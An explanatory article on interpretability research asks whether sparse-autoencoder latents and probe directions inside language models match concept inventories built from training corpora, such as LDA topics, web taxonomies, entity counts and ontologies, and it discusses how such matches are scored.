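# Do features found inside models match concepts found in their training data?

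## What features, concepts and a match between them are

Interpretability is the study of what happens inside trained neural networks, including how this relates to their training data. A language model learns from a corpus, a large collection of text. Researchers can list the concepts in that corpus without examining the model. These concepts include subjects such as cookery or contract law, and smaller properties such as "is written in French". Researchers can also examine the model and list what its internal numbers track. Comparing the two lists shows which concepts in the data the model learned to represent, and whether it represents anything the data do not contain.

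*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a concept as a distinct, reusable unit of information that stays the same across contexts and may have no natural human description. Comparing concepts with features requires a more practical definition, in which a concept is a property that a person or a program can mark as present or absent in a text. A concept inventory is a list of such properties that researchers draw up without looking inside the model. They can make one with topic models, for example, which find words that tend to occur in the same documents.

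### Concepts as directions

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called the activation, which often contains several thousand numbers. Individual numbers in this vector, called neurons, match concepts poorly. For example, *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes one neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

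Most researchers therefore look for directions, which combine many neurons. The linear representation hypothesis holds that an activation $x$ is roughly a weighted sum of fixed directions, one for each concept:

$$x \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots + z_M d_M$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction for concept $i$ and $z_i$ is the strength of that concept in the text at hand. A feature is one of these directions. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) separates a strong version of the hypothesis, that every feature is a direction, from a weak version, that some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, some language models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which takes a plane rather than a single direction. The weak version is hard to refute, and showing that one feature in one model is a direction gives little evidence about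 other features or other models.

*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) points out that the number of concepts, $M$, should be far larger than the number of dimensions, $n$. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ directions at right angles. Superposition is the hypothesis that models store more features than dimensions by letting the directions overlap a little. *Math for AI safety* (2026) gives the standard result that the number of almost-perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so there is room for many more features. But overlap causes interference, which means that a readout of one feature also picks up part of any overlapping feature that is active at the same moment.

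Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) work through the smallest case of superposition in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*. Two features share one number, $h = f_1 - f_2$, where each $f$ is 1 if its concept is present and 0 if not. A readout that takes the positive part of $h$ for the first feature and the negative part for the second is right unless both concepts occur together, in which case the features cancel and both concepts look absent. If each concept occurs independently in one input in a hundred, both occur together in one in ten thousand, and the readout recovers about 99% of the variance of each feature. A linear readout recovers at most half, however rare the concepts are.

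How rare concepts are in the data affects how a model can store them. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), which Bricken and colleagues build on, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks and found that superposition can arise when the useful features are sparse in the data. Superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models because, as Barez and colleagues note, neurons can respond to several concepts even when there are enough neurons for each concept to have its own.

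### The sparse autoencoder

A researcher who suspects superposition has the activations and wants both the directions and the strengths. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that estimates the two together. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained very large ones on Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. In slightly simplified notation, their encoder, decoder and loss are

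$$z_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(e_i \cdot x + b_i)$$

$$\hat{x} = c + \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i d_i$$

$$L = \text{average over } x \text{ of } \Big[\, \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{F} z_i \|d_i\| \,\Big]$$

The symbols are these:

- $x$ is the activation, and $\hat{x}$ is the autoencoder's reconstruction of it.
- $F$ is the number of latents, the units of the autoencoder, and $i$ numbers them.
- $e_i$ is the vector of encoder weights for latent $i$, and $b_i$ is a bias that raises or lowers the point at which the latent switches on.
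- ReLU is the function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest alone.
- $z_i$ is the value of latent $i$ on this activation.
- $d_i$ is the decoder vector of latent $i$, its direction in activation space, and $c$ is a constant offset.
- $\|\cdot\|$ is the length of a vector.
- $\lambda$ is a number that the researcher sets to fix the price of using latents.

Training adjusts $e_i$, $b_i$, $d_i$ and $c$ to lower $L$. The first term of the loss penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises large latent values, which pushes most of them to zero. The factor $\|d_i\|$ prevents training from lowering the second term by shrinking every $z_i$ and lengthening every $d_i$ to match, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged.

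A dictionary (the full set of latents) with three latents in two dimensions is small enough to check by hand. This example takes its geometry, three directions at 120 degrees to one another, from Shi and colleagues, but its labels and numbers are invented. The direction $d_1 = (1, 0)$ stands for legal text, $d_2 = (-0.5, 0.87)$ for French and $d_3 = (-0.5, -0.87)$ for cookery. Each $e_i$ equals $d_i$, the biases and the offset are zero, and $\lambda = 0.1$.

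| What the text contains | $x$ | Latent values $z$ | $\hat{x}$ | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal, strength 2 | (2, 0) | (2, 0, 0) | (2, 0) | 0 | 0.20 |
| Legal, strength 2; French, strength 1 | (1.5, 0.87) | (1.5, 0, 0) | (1.5, 0) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| All three, strength 1 | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |

On the first text, the encoder computes 2, −1 and −1, ReLU sets the negative numbers to zero, and the result is exact. On the second, which is partly French, the legal direction overlaps negatively with the French one and cancels it, so the French latent stays at zero. On the third, the three directions sum to zero and the autoencoder misses all three concepts. The loss is still zero, because it measures how well the autoencoder rebuilds the activation, not whether the latents recover the concepts.

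Real dictionaries are much larger. Templeton and colleagues trained three, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. On average, fewer than 300 latents were active on a token, and together they explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. In the largest dictionary, roughly 65% of the latents were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. The researcher chooses the dictionary's size, $F$, so it doesn't measure how many concepts a model has. Templeton and colleagues call the units "features", but Shi and colleagues prefer "latents" because the method has not yet established whether the units coincide with the model's own features.

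### Probes

A probe starts from the other end. The researcher names a concept, collects texts with and without it, and fits a simple classifier to the activations, usually

$$\hat{y} = g(w \cdot x + b)$$

where $w$ and $b$ are learned weights and $g$ turns the result into a probability $\hat{y}$ that the concept is present. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, put the difference neatly: concepts are inputs to a probe and outputs of an autoencoder. An autoencoder receives no labels. Its latents come out with numbers, and someone has to work out afterwards what each one tracks. For a concept already on the list the probe is usually the better detector. Peng and colleagues cite a test on 113 classification tasks in which classifiers built on latents did not beat classifiers built directly on the activations. But no probe will turn up a concept that nobody thought to name.

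High probe accuracy shows that a simple rule can recover the concept from the activation, but not that the model uses the concept or even that training put it there. Shi and colleagues report that probes on a chess model with random weights scored 0.89 for castling rights, which correlate with the move number and the notation used for the moves. One safeguard is a control task, in which the researcher fits the same kind of probe to random labels and subtracts its accuracy from the real probe's accuracy.

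Low accuracy is ambiguous too, because the model may represent the information in different terms from those the probe tests. Nanda and colleagues (2023), whose result Lee and colleagues recount, probed a small model trained only on records of moves in Othello, a board game in which players place discs and flip their opponent's. The first probes, which distinguished black discs from white, reached only 62–75% accuracy. Probes that distinguished the current player's discs from the opponent's reached 99% at the fourth layer. The model did track the board, but by player rather than by colour.

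### Labels for latents

Researchers use language models to label latents when there are millions of them. One model receives texts on which a latent has high values, often with texts on which it does not, and writes a short description. A second model receives the description and new texts and predicts where the latent is active. The auto-interpretability score measures how well these predictions match the latent's actual values. In "simulation" the second model predicts a value for every token, in "detection" it identifies the passages on which the latent is active, and in "fuzzing" it judges whether the marked tokens are the ones on which the latent is active. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for autoencoders, uses detection with fourteen passages for each latent: two with the highest values, two sampled in proportion to their values and ten chosen at random. If the latent is inactive on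 the ten random passages, a model that always answers "no" is right on 71% of the passages.

The level of a score therefore needs to be compared with a baseline. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, examined stored fuzzing runs for GPT-2 small, an early language model, and found that a rule that counts marked tokens and ignores the description could beat the model judges. Given the number of marks in the negative examples, the rule reached a balanced accuracy of 0.969, against 0.838 for the judges. Chen did not find that published rankings of latents are wrong. Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, found that the choice of corpus, sample, describing model and wording affected scores more than the design of the autoencoder did, which is a separate reason to compare scores across papers with care. Detection was the most robust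 method in their tests and fuzzing the least.

### Four outcomes of a comparison

The simplest match between an inventory of concepts and a dictionary of features is one concept paired with one feature. In their largest dictionary, Templeton and colleagues found a latent whose highest values fall almost entirely on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. It also responds to pictures of the bridge, although they trained the dictionary on text alone. To test the latent's specificity, they had another model rate how well about a thousand passages that activated it fitted its description, and the passages with high values fitted well. They found it harder to test at scale how reliably the latent responds when a text does mention the bridge. A good match must pass both tests, because a latent that responded to one mention in ten, and to nothing else, would be specific but would miss most mentions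 of the bridge.

Some concepts have no matching feature. The model may not represent them, or the dictionary may have missed them. A probe helps to tell which. Shi and colleagues describe a study of chess models in which linear probes fell short on 6 of 15 strategy concepts, and the dictionaries did worst on the same concepts. This suggests that the weakness was at least partly in the model.

Other concepts are spread over several features. In a larger dictionary, one broad latent may split into narrower ones, an effect called feature splitting. For example, a latent for "bank" may be replaced by one for investment banks and one for river banks. The individual latents may not make sense on their own. Shi and colleagues report that in GPT-2 small, a simple binary property of word order was scattered over at least ten latents, each active on a small and mostly separate set of prompts. In a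 related effect called absorption, a latent that seems to match a concept fails to activate on some examples of it. One latent in Google's Gemma 2 model responded to words beginning with S but stayed at zero on "short", where a latent for that particular word activated instead.

Last, some features match no concept in the inventory. Peng and colleagues reproduce one such label from work on language models, "Something that ends in 'it'", which no list of subjects would include. A match may be missing because the inventory is too short, because the latent serves some internal function in the model, or because the latent is a by-product of the autoencoder. Coverage, the share of inventory concepts for which researchers find a matching feature, does not count these unmatched latents, so a dictionary could reach full coverage while most of its latents remain unexplained.

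### Three senses of "absent from the data"

Latents of this last kind are where one would look for abstractions that a model formed without finding them in its data. What would count as a discovery depends on the meaning of "absent":

- An abstraction is *unnamed* if no word or label for it occurs in the data.
- It is *unlisted* if the inventory lacks it, although someone could work it out from the statistics of the data.
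- It is *unrecoverable* if no analysis of the data, however thorough, could yield it.

The Othello model's training records list the squares on which the players placed their discs, move by move, but not who owns the disc on a given square halfway through a game. The model still has a feature for ownership. If data contain only the concepts they name, then the model represents an abstraction that its data do not contain.

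Ownership is also unlisted if the inventory contains only moves and their frequencies, but its status depends on who made the inventory. An analyst who replayed the games and flipped the discs would list ownership too, and the same feature would then be an ordinary match, with no change to the model.

On the strictest reading, the answer is no. The moves and the rules of the game determine the whole board, and a large collection of legal games contains ample evidence of the rules, so ownership can be recovered from the data. An unrecoverable property would be whether the discs were made of wood or plastic, for example. A probe for that should do no better than a probe for random labels. If it did, the first explanation to check would be a leak. For instance, a club that owned the wooden sets might have favoured one opening, which would make the material recoverable from the moves.

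## How concept inventories are built from a corpus

Unlike Othello, a corpus of web pages has no short set of rules from which to list its concepts, and the list depends heavily on how researchers make it. Some count words, some ask a language model to sort pages into categories, and others borrow a dictionary or database that people compiled for another purpose. All of these methods miss things that a model could learn from the same text.

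### Topic models

The best-known topic model is latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), which Blei, Ng and Jordan introduced in *Latent Dirichlet Allocation* (2003). A topic in LDA is a list of probabilities, one for each word in the vocabulary, and each document mixes several topics. The model describes an imaginary procedure for writing a document:

1. Choose the number of words, $N$.
2. Choose the document's mix of topics, $\theta$, a list of $K$ shares that add up to 1. The shares come from a Dirichlet distribution, whose parameters $\alpha$ control how evenly documents tend to spread over the topics.
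3. For each word, choose a topic $t_n$ according to the shares in $\theta$, then choose a word according to that topic's word probabilities.

Real documents aren't written this way, but an algorithm can work backward from their words alone, searching for the topics and mixes that make those words most probable. Computing an exact answer is infeasible, so Blei and colleagues use an approximation that alternates between estimating each document's mix with the topics held fixed and re-estimating the topics with the mixes held fixed.

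An invented example with two topics and four words shows how a document gets its mix:

| Word | Probability in the law topic | Probability in the cookery topic | Times in the document |
|---|---|---|---|
| contract | 0.5 | 0 | 3 |
| court | 0.3 | 0 | 2 |
| serve | 0.2 | 0.3 | 2 |
| flour | 0 | 0.7 | 1 |

"Contract" and "court" must come from the law topic and "flour" from the cookery topic. "Serve" could come from either, since courts serve papers and cooks serve food. If $\theta$ is the share of law, the probability of these eight words is proportional to

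$$\theta^5 \,\big(0.2\,\theta + 0.3\,(1-\theta)\big)^2 \,(1-\theta)$$

This is highest when $\theta$ is about 0.81. Each "serve" then has a probability of about 0.74 of coming from the law topic, even though the word is more typical of cookery, because the rest of the document is mostly about law.

The researcher supplies the word counts and fixes the number of topics in advance. The topic model then produces lists of words, which somebody has to name. Blei and colleagues fitted 100 topics to 16,000 Associated Press news articles and named some of them "Arts", "Budgets", "Children" and "Education". The top words for "Education" include "school", "students" and "teachers", but also "Manigat", "Namphy" and "Haiti", which relate to Haitian politics. So one topic can combine two concepts that a reader would keep separate. Blei and colleagues say in a footnote that they make "no epistemological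 claims" about topics beyond their usefulness for representing word probabilities.

LDA ignores word order. In one article, it assigned the words of "William Randolph Hearst Foundation" to several different topics. Researchers usually delete very common words such as "the" and "of" before fitting the model, which removes much of the grammar. LDA also has no access to spelling, because it treats each word as a numbered entry. No LDA topic could match the latent labelled "Something that ends in 'it'" unless words ending in "it" happened to appear in the same documents.

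### Clusters of document embeddings

A document embedding is one vector that a neural network computes for a whole text, and similar texts get nearby vectors. The simplest way to turn embeddings into an inventory is k-means clustering. The algorithm places $k$ centres among the vectors, assigns each document to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its documents' vectors. It repeats the last two steps until little changes.

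In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) clustered a web corpus of 200 billion tokens. They compared the clusters with two other sets of labels, one for each page's topic and one for its format (a news article or a tutorial, for example). Their measure, normalised mutual information, is 0 when two labellings are unrelated and 1 when each determines the other. With 24 clusters, it was 0.46 for topic and 0.13 for format, and with 576 clusters, both values were within 0.03 of these. An inventory made this way would therefore capture much about topics and little about formats, however finely the researcher divided it.

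The clusters have no names at first. BERTopic, a popular tool, describes each one by its most distinctive words. *Discovering Multi-Scale Semantic Structure in Text Corpora* (2025) instead uses a language model to name groups of scientific abstracts. It arranges the abstracts in a tree, where small groups merge step by step into broader fields, so it doesn't have to commit to one number of clusters.

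Plain clustering puts each document in exactly one cluster, so a page on wine law has to count as either wine or law. The clusters also depend on what the embedding network learned. It was trained on text much like the training data of the model under study, and both may miss the same things. Some of the agreement between clusters and features could therefore come from the similarity between the two networks.

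### Taxonomies for web corpora

Wettig and colleagues compared their clusters with labels from WebOrganizer, a taxonomy they designed. They looked through existing web directories, drafted categories, had a large language model (Llama 3.1 405B) classify sample pages, and revised the categories where its classifications were uncertain. The final taxonomy has 24 topics and 24 formats. Running such a large model on the whole corpus would have cost too much, so they trained small classifiers to reproduce its labels.

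A list this short merges many categories. Mathematics falls under science and technology, and recipes count as tutorials. Comment sections share a category with discussion forums because the model couldn't reliably tell them apart. These decisions spread when others adopt the list, as *Improving Romanian LLM Pretraining Data using Diversity and Quality Filtering* (2025) does to compare web text across languages.

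Larger schemes label each page in more ways. *Essential-Web v1.0* (2025), from Essential AI, covers 23.6 billion documents with twelve labels each, including a library-style subject code at three levels, such as 5 for science, 51 for mathematics and 512 for algebra. Other labels cover the type of page, its educational level and the depth of its reasoning. *propella-1* (2026) annotates more than three billion documents with 18 properties each. The Essential-Web labels come from a few short lists but occur in 14.1 million distinct combinations. That number is comparable to the number of latents in a large dictionary, but a latent for algebra would match one label rather than thousands of combinations.

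In all of these schemes, people choose the possible labels before running the classifier on the corpus. In *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026) instead derived the labels from the documents. Their system, Atlas, extracts hundreds of millions of free-form tags from millions of documents and merges them into just over 33,000 concepts. A trained annotator then marks these concepts on chunks of text instead of whole documents, and it has covered more than a trillion tokens. These labels are much closer to what is needed for a comparison with features. However, Madsen and colleagues built Atlas to train their own model, Steerling-8B, to represent its concepts. Because of that training, a match between Atlas and the directions inside Steerling-8B is little evidence of what models learn on their own. Atlas would be a fairer test of a model that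 wasn't trained on its labels.

### Counts of names and word pairs

Some inventories list words or names and record how often each occurs. Researchers use them to study how often a concept must appear before a model represents it, so errors in the counts affect the answer.

Infini-gram is a search index that counts how often a phrase occurs in a very large corpus. It matches tokens, which differ between "Asthma", "asthma" and the same word after a space. *Counting Clues* (2025), which counts medical diagnoses and the clinical concepts mentioned near them, therefore searches for four written forms of each term and combines the results. Infini-gram can find two terms together only if they are within 1,000 tokens of each other, and it estimates the number of pairs when either term occurs more than 500,000 times.

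Counts also depend on the window of text used. *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models* (2025) estimates how often a text states a fact about a subject and an object by counting how often the two occur together. It compares counts within whole documents with counts within the token sequences used to train OLMo, an open language model. The two agree closely, but the counts for the training sequences are about 6% lower, because two names in the same long document may never appear in the same sequence.

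A harder problem is that people refer to the same thing in many ways. An article about the Buffalo Bills, an American football team, may call them "Buffalo", "the Bills" or "the team", and "Buffalo" may also mean the city. *LMEnt* (Gottesman, Gilaie-Dotan and colleagues, 2025) handled this for the English Wikipedia by combining the links that editors inserted, a program that matches names to database entries, and a program that works out what pronouns and descriptions refer to. The result has about 400 million mentions of more than 7 million entities. In searches for all the text about an entity, this method beat string search for 66–80% of entities. Its precision stayed above 97%, while that of string search fell as low as 27% as it returned more results.

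Even with perfect matching, an entity's frequency can be counted in two ways. *Revisiting Non-Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes how often a corpus mentions an entity under any name from how often it uses one particular name. A latent that responds to "the Big Apple" but not to "New York" should be paired with the frequency of "the Big Apple" alone.

How often a concept appears in a corpus can also correlate with the concept's other properties. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) reports how often 215 countries and territories are mentioned in the training corpus of OLMo-2-13B. A few, such as the United States and France, appear far more often than most. On logarithmic scales, the number of mentions has a correlation of 0.62 with land area. A direction that seems to represent a country's size might therefore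 partly represent how often people write about that country.

Inventories of names leave out concepts that appear in the text without a name to search for, such as irony or the step in a proof where the author assumes the opposite of the claim.

### Ontologies

An ontology is a human-written catalogue of concepts and the relations between them. WordNet groups English words into about 117,000 sets of synonyms and arranges the nouns from general to specific, so a spaniel is listed as a kind of dog and a dog as a kind of animal. Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, has more than 100 million entries. Both supply relations as well as names, unlike the word counts.

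An ontology describes the world, not a particular corpus, so researchers have to check separately which of its concepts the text contains. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) keeps only the single-word WordNet nouns that occur in Wikipedia, which excludes terms such as "ice cream". It then removes all other words from the text and counts how often these nouns appear within 16 places of each other, weighting neighbouring pairs 16 times as much as the most distant ones.

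The number of times an entity appears in Wikidata is a poor guide to how often it appears in training text. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't* (2025) found a correlation of only 0.291 between the logarithms of the Wikidata counts and those from the Dolma training corpus, for entities in a large subset of Wikidata. WordNet and Wikidata also don't help with cataloguing tone, page layout or programming style, all of which can help a language model predict text.

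### Dozens of topics, thousands of latents

These inventories differ in size by a factor of more than 100,000. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2025) uses a medium-sized dictionary with 65,536 latents, trained on activations of Llama 3.3 70B.

| Inventory | Number of entries | What gets the label | Latents per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebOrganizer topics | 24 | Web page | 2,731 |
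| LDA on news articles | 100 | Word and document | 655 |
| Atlas | 33,000 | Chunk of text | 2 |
| WordNet | 117,000 | Meaning of a word | 0.6 |
| Entities in Wikipedia | 7 million | Mention | 0.009 |

If each match had to pair one entry with one latent, at most 24 of this dictionary's 65,536 latents could match a WebOrganizer topic. Wikipedia has far more entities than the dictionary has latents, so fewer than 1% of those entities could have a latent of their own. A coverage figure therefore depends on the relative sizes of the inventory and the dictionary, regardless of what the model learned.

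The lists also differ in how many of their entries apply to a piece of text. In one news article that Blei and colleagues examined, only four of the 100 topics accounted for a noticeable number of words. *Towards data-centric interpretability with sparse autoencoders*, an earlier account of the work by Jiang and colleagues, reports an average of 121 active latents per token.

Jiang and colleagues use the dictionary as an inventory. They run a text through Llama, take the highest value that each latent reaches in it, and treat the active latents as tags. *Model Directions, Not Words* (2025) fits LDA to latents instead of words. Both are reasonable ways to describe a corpus. But a match between such an inventory and another dictionary would be partly circular as evidence about what models learn, because both come from autoencoders.

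### The autoencoder loss as a topic model

Sparse autoencoder latents can take the place of words in LDA because the two methods have similar mathematics. *Sparse Autoencoders are Topic Models* (Girrbach and Akata, 2026) derives the autoencoder loss from a continuous version of LDA. It shows that minimising this loss gives a maximum a posteriori estimate, which is the most probable set of hidden values given the data and the prior (the distribution assumed for those values before seeing the data).

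Their derivation concerns document embeddings, with one vector $x$ for each document. Where LDA builds a document out of words, their model builds an embedding by adding up $N$ small vectors:

$$x = \sum_{n=1}^{N} s_n v_n + \varepsilon$$

The mix of topics $\theta$ comes from a Dirichlet distribution, and the number of contributions $N$ comes from a Poisson distribution with mean $\rho$. Each contribution has a topic $t_n$ drawn from $\theta$. The contribution's direction $v_n$ comes from a Gaussian distribution centred on the topic's direction $d_{t_n}$, and its nonnegative strength $s_n$ comes from a Gamma distribution. The last term, $\varepsilon$, is Gaussian noise with variance $\sigma^2$ in every dimension.

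Girrbach and Akata make three assumptions:

- There are very many contributions and each is very small. The mean $\rho$ goes to infinity while the shape parameter of the Gamma distribution, $\alpha_0$, goes to zero, so that their product approaches a finite number $\kappa$.
- All contributions from a topic point the same way, because the spread around $d_k$ shrinks to zero.
- Given $\theta$, the total strength of each topic is independent of the total strengths of the others.

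The derivation then takes five steps.

1. Let $z_k$ be the total strength of the contributions from topic $k$. Since they all point along $d_k$, the embedding becomes $x = \sum_k z_k d_k + \varepsilon$. This is the autoencoder's decoder without its constant offset, and $z_k$ plays the part of a latent's value.
2. With very many tiny contributions, $z_k$ follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa\theta_k$ and a rate $\beta$ that all topics share.
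3. Because the topics are independent, the overall strength $S = \sum_k z_k$ follows a Gamma distribution with shape $\kappa$, and the shares $z_k/S$ follow a Dirichlet distribution centred on $\theta$. If $\kappa$ is large, the shares stay close to $\theta$, which allows the substitution $z_k = S\theta_k$.
4. By Bayes' rule, the most probable values are those that minimise

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\Big\|x - \sum_k z_k d_k\Big\|^2 + \beta S + (1-\kappa)\log S + \sum_k (1-\alpha_k)\log\theta_k$$

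5. Setting $\kappa$ and every $\alpha_k$ to 1 removes both logarithms. Since no $z_k$ is negative, $S$ is just the sum of the latent values, also called their L1 norm, and what remains is

$$\frac{1}{2\sigma^2}\|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \beta\sum_k z_k$$

Multiplying this by $2\sigma^2$ gives the usual autoencoder loss for decoder vectors of length 1, with $\lambda = 2\sigma^2\beta$. The penalty on latents, $\lambda$, should therefore be higher when the embeddings are noisier or when topics are typically weaker. Autoencoders underestimate latent values because the prior favours small ones. For an embedding of length 2 along a single direction, with $\lambda = 0.1$, the loss is lowest at $z = 1.95$ rather than 2.

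Many recent autoencoders keep a fixed number of the largest latents instead of using an L1 penalty. Girrbach and Akata give a similar derivation for these, replacing the assumption of many small contributions with a hard limit on the number of active topics.

The derivation's weak point is that the substitution in step 3 needs a large $\kappa$, but step 5 sets $\kappa$ to 1, where the shares can lie far from $\theta$. An independent exponential prior on each $z_k$ also leads to the same loss more directly, because it produces the L1 penalty without topics, documents or a Dirichlet distribution. The topic model is therefore one valid interpretation of the loss, but the loss alone gives no reason to prefer it over others.

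### From documents to tokens

Researchers usually use activations for single tokens to train the dictionaries they compare with a model's training data. Each assumption is harder to defend for these activations.

A document embedding summarises hundreds of words, so it plausibly sums many small contributions, whereas one layer might supply most of a feature in a token's activation at once. Under the exponential prior, a concept is also more likely to be weakly present than strongly present. This suits a theme that a text can touch on lightly, but not a yes-or-no property such as castling rights in chess, whose values would probably cluster around two points.

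Some models arrange the days of the week around a circle, which violates the assumption that each topic has a single direction. Feature splitting may be a sign of a milder violation. If the contributions of "bank" spread over a range of directions, a larger dictionary can lower its loss by covering the range with several latents.

Independence looks like the least realistic of the three. Girrbach and Akata call it a restriction and suggest that autoencoders with a built-in hierarchy could relax it. In language, one concept often implies or excludes another. Every mention of a spaniel is also a mention of a dog, and a word is rarely both French and German. In the absorption example, every "short" begins with S. The penalty is lower when one latent represents both facts than when two do, so the general latent does not activate on that word.

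Girrbach and Akata conclude that latents are best understood as themes that combine to explain an embedding, rather than as individual mechanisms for controlling a model. The derivation and their experiments support this for document embeddings, but for token activations, "theme" is more of an analogy. The Golden Gate Bridge latent responds to particular mentions of the bridge, which is narrower than what most people would call a theme.

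### Autoencoders against ordinary topic models

If autoencoders are topic models, they should produce good topics. Girrbach and Akata tested this with SAE-TM, which trains an autoencoder with 3,072 latents on document embeddings, learns which words go with each latent, and merges latents with similar words into 50 to 500 topics. They compared SAE-TM with eight neural topic models, which use neural networks to fit topics, on five collections of text.

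One test gives a language model five of a topic's top words and one word from another topic, and asks it to find the intruder. Guessing would succeed 17% of the time. With 50 topics, the language model found the intruder an average of 54% of the time for SAE-TM and 45% for the best competitor. With 500 topics, the averages were 40% and 32%. SAE-TM did worse than a competitor in some individual comparisons. With 300 topics on a collection of newsgroup posts, for example, a model called CombinedTM scored 48% and SAE-TM 39%. SAE-TM also came second for how different its topics were from one another.

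Coherent topics don't necessarily fit their documents. When Girrbach and Akata showed the judge a document and a topic that SAE-TM had found in it, the judge agreed that the topic was relevant only 38% of the time. The next best method scored 29%.

Plain LDA was not among the eight competitors, and six of them worked from word counts, so some of the advantage may come from the embeddings rather than the autoencoder. *Beyond Top Words* (Joh and Yu, 2026) gives a cleaner comparison. The first stage of its system, MonoTM, fits ordinary LDA but replaces the words with the latents of an autoencoder trained on document embeddings. Joh and Yu compared it with LDA on words and with five other topic models, and gave the same embeddings to every model that uses them. The score, micro-F1, measures how well the topics recover the categories that people assigned in each collection, and a perfect score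 is 1.

| Collection | Categories | LDA on words | Best other topic model | LDA on latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 Newsgroups | 20 | 0.367 | 0.577 | 0.677 |
| Web of Science | 7 | 0.515 | 0.551 | 0.575 |
| Reuters | 47 | 0.345 | 0.254 | 0.319 |

Latents did much better than words on newsgroup posts and somewhat better on scientific abstracts. Words did better on Reuters news stories, where a few categories dominate, although latents scored slightly higher on a version of the measure that gives rare categories equal weight (0.209 against 0.202). Joh and Yu averaged the latents' scores over a range of autoencoder settings that they picked because it scored well on these same collections, so the averages may be slightly inflated.

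Their most useful result for matching is that the latents easiest to describe are not the ones that best recover human categories. When they raised the number of active latents per document from 8 to 32 on the newsgroup posts, the share of latents with a label that predicted their activity fell from 35% to 14%, while the score rose from 0.56 to 0.66. Removing the poorly described latents generally made the topics worse. Discarding latents with low auto-interpretability scores before comparing them with an inventory may therefore lose information about the corpus.

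Joh and Yu also looked at poorly described latents that were strongly tied to a topic. In the Reuters stories, keyword rules flagged 71% of them as reflecting format, register or numbers, such as the conventions of financial reporting. A list of subjects would not include these features.

### How much agreement to expect in advance

LDA and sparse autoencoders both represent each item as a mixture of a few patterns that recur across the collection. Their results are therefore likely to agree somewhat even if the network that produced the autoencoder's input vectors has learned nothing.

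To see this, give every word $w$ a random vector $r_w$ and represent each document by the sum of the vectors of its words. If the documents follow LDA, with $\beta_{kw}$ for the probability of word $w$ in topic $k$, the expected vector for a document of $N$ words is

$$N \sum_k \theta_k\, g_k, \qquad g_k = \sum_w \beta_{kw}\, r_w$$

Each topic has its own direction $g_k$. In the four-word example, the direction for law is $0.5\,r_{\text{contract}} + 0.3\,r_{\text{court}} + 0.2\,r_{\text{serve}}$. If most documents draw on only a few topics, these sums are the kind of sparse mixture that an autoencoder's loss favors, so an autoencoder trained on them may well learn a latent for law. That latent would match the law topic even though nobody trained the word vectors.

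The argument is weaker for token activations, which mix in the surrounding words less evenly than a plain sum does. Still, researchers who report that a model's latents match the topics in its training data should also report how well latents from random word vectors match those topics. Matches that depend on word order are harder to attribute to summed word vectors, because "the court sued the contractor" and "the contractor sued the court" have the same sum.

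## How features are matched to concepts and the match is scored

To show that a latent matches the law topic, researchers need labelled text, a rule for when the latent counts as active, and a score for how well its activity overlaps with the labels. The same latent can count as a match or a miss depending on these choices.

### From labels to a score

The usual procedure has five steps:

1. Label examples. People or a classifier mark each token, passage or image as having the concept or not.
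2. Run the examples through the model and the autoencoder, and record the value of every latent on each one. When the labels apply to whole passages, researchers can take the latent's highest value in the passage, as Wu, Arora and colleagues do in *AxBench* (2025).
3. Choose a threshold above which a latent counts as active. The simplest threshold is zero. *MAxBench* (2026) instead tries several cut-offs for each latent and checks how well the results correlate with the labels.
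4. Score the overlap between the examples on which the latent is active and the examples that have the concept.
5. Pick the latent or group of latents with the best score, then score it again on new examples.

Precision, $P$, is the share of the latent's active examples that have the concept. Recall, $R$, is the share of the concept's examples on which the latent is active. F1 combines the two and is high only when both are high:

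$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

In this invented example, a concept applies to 1,000 of 1,000,000 tokens. Latent A is broad, while latents B and C are narrow and never active on the same token. Latent D is active on the same 900 concept tokens as A but has ten times as many false positives.

| Latent | Active tokens | Correct | Precision | Recall | F1 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,500 | 900 | 0.60 | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.950 |
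| B | 474 | 450 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.725 |
| C | 474 | 450 | 0.95 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.725 |
| B or C | 948 | 900 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.950 |
| D | 6,900 | 900 | 0.13 | 0.90 | 0.23 | 0.947 |

A search for the best single latent would pick A, although B and C together match the concept much better. If a match required an F1 of 0.8, no single latent would match this concept, but B and C together would. Accuracy would be useless here, because a latent that was never active would be right on 99.9% of the tokens.

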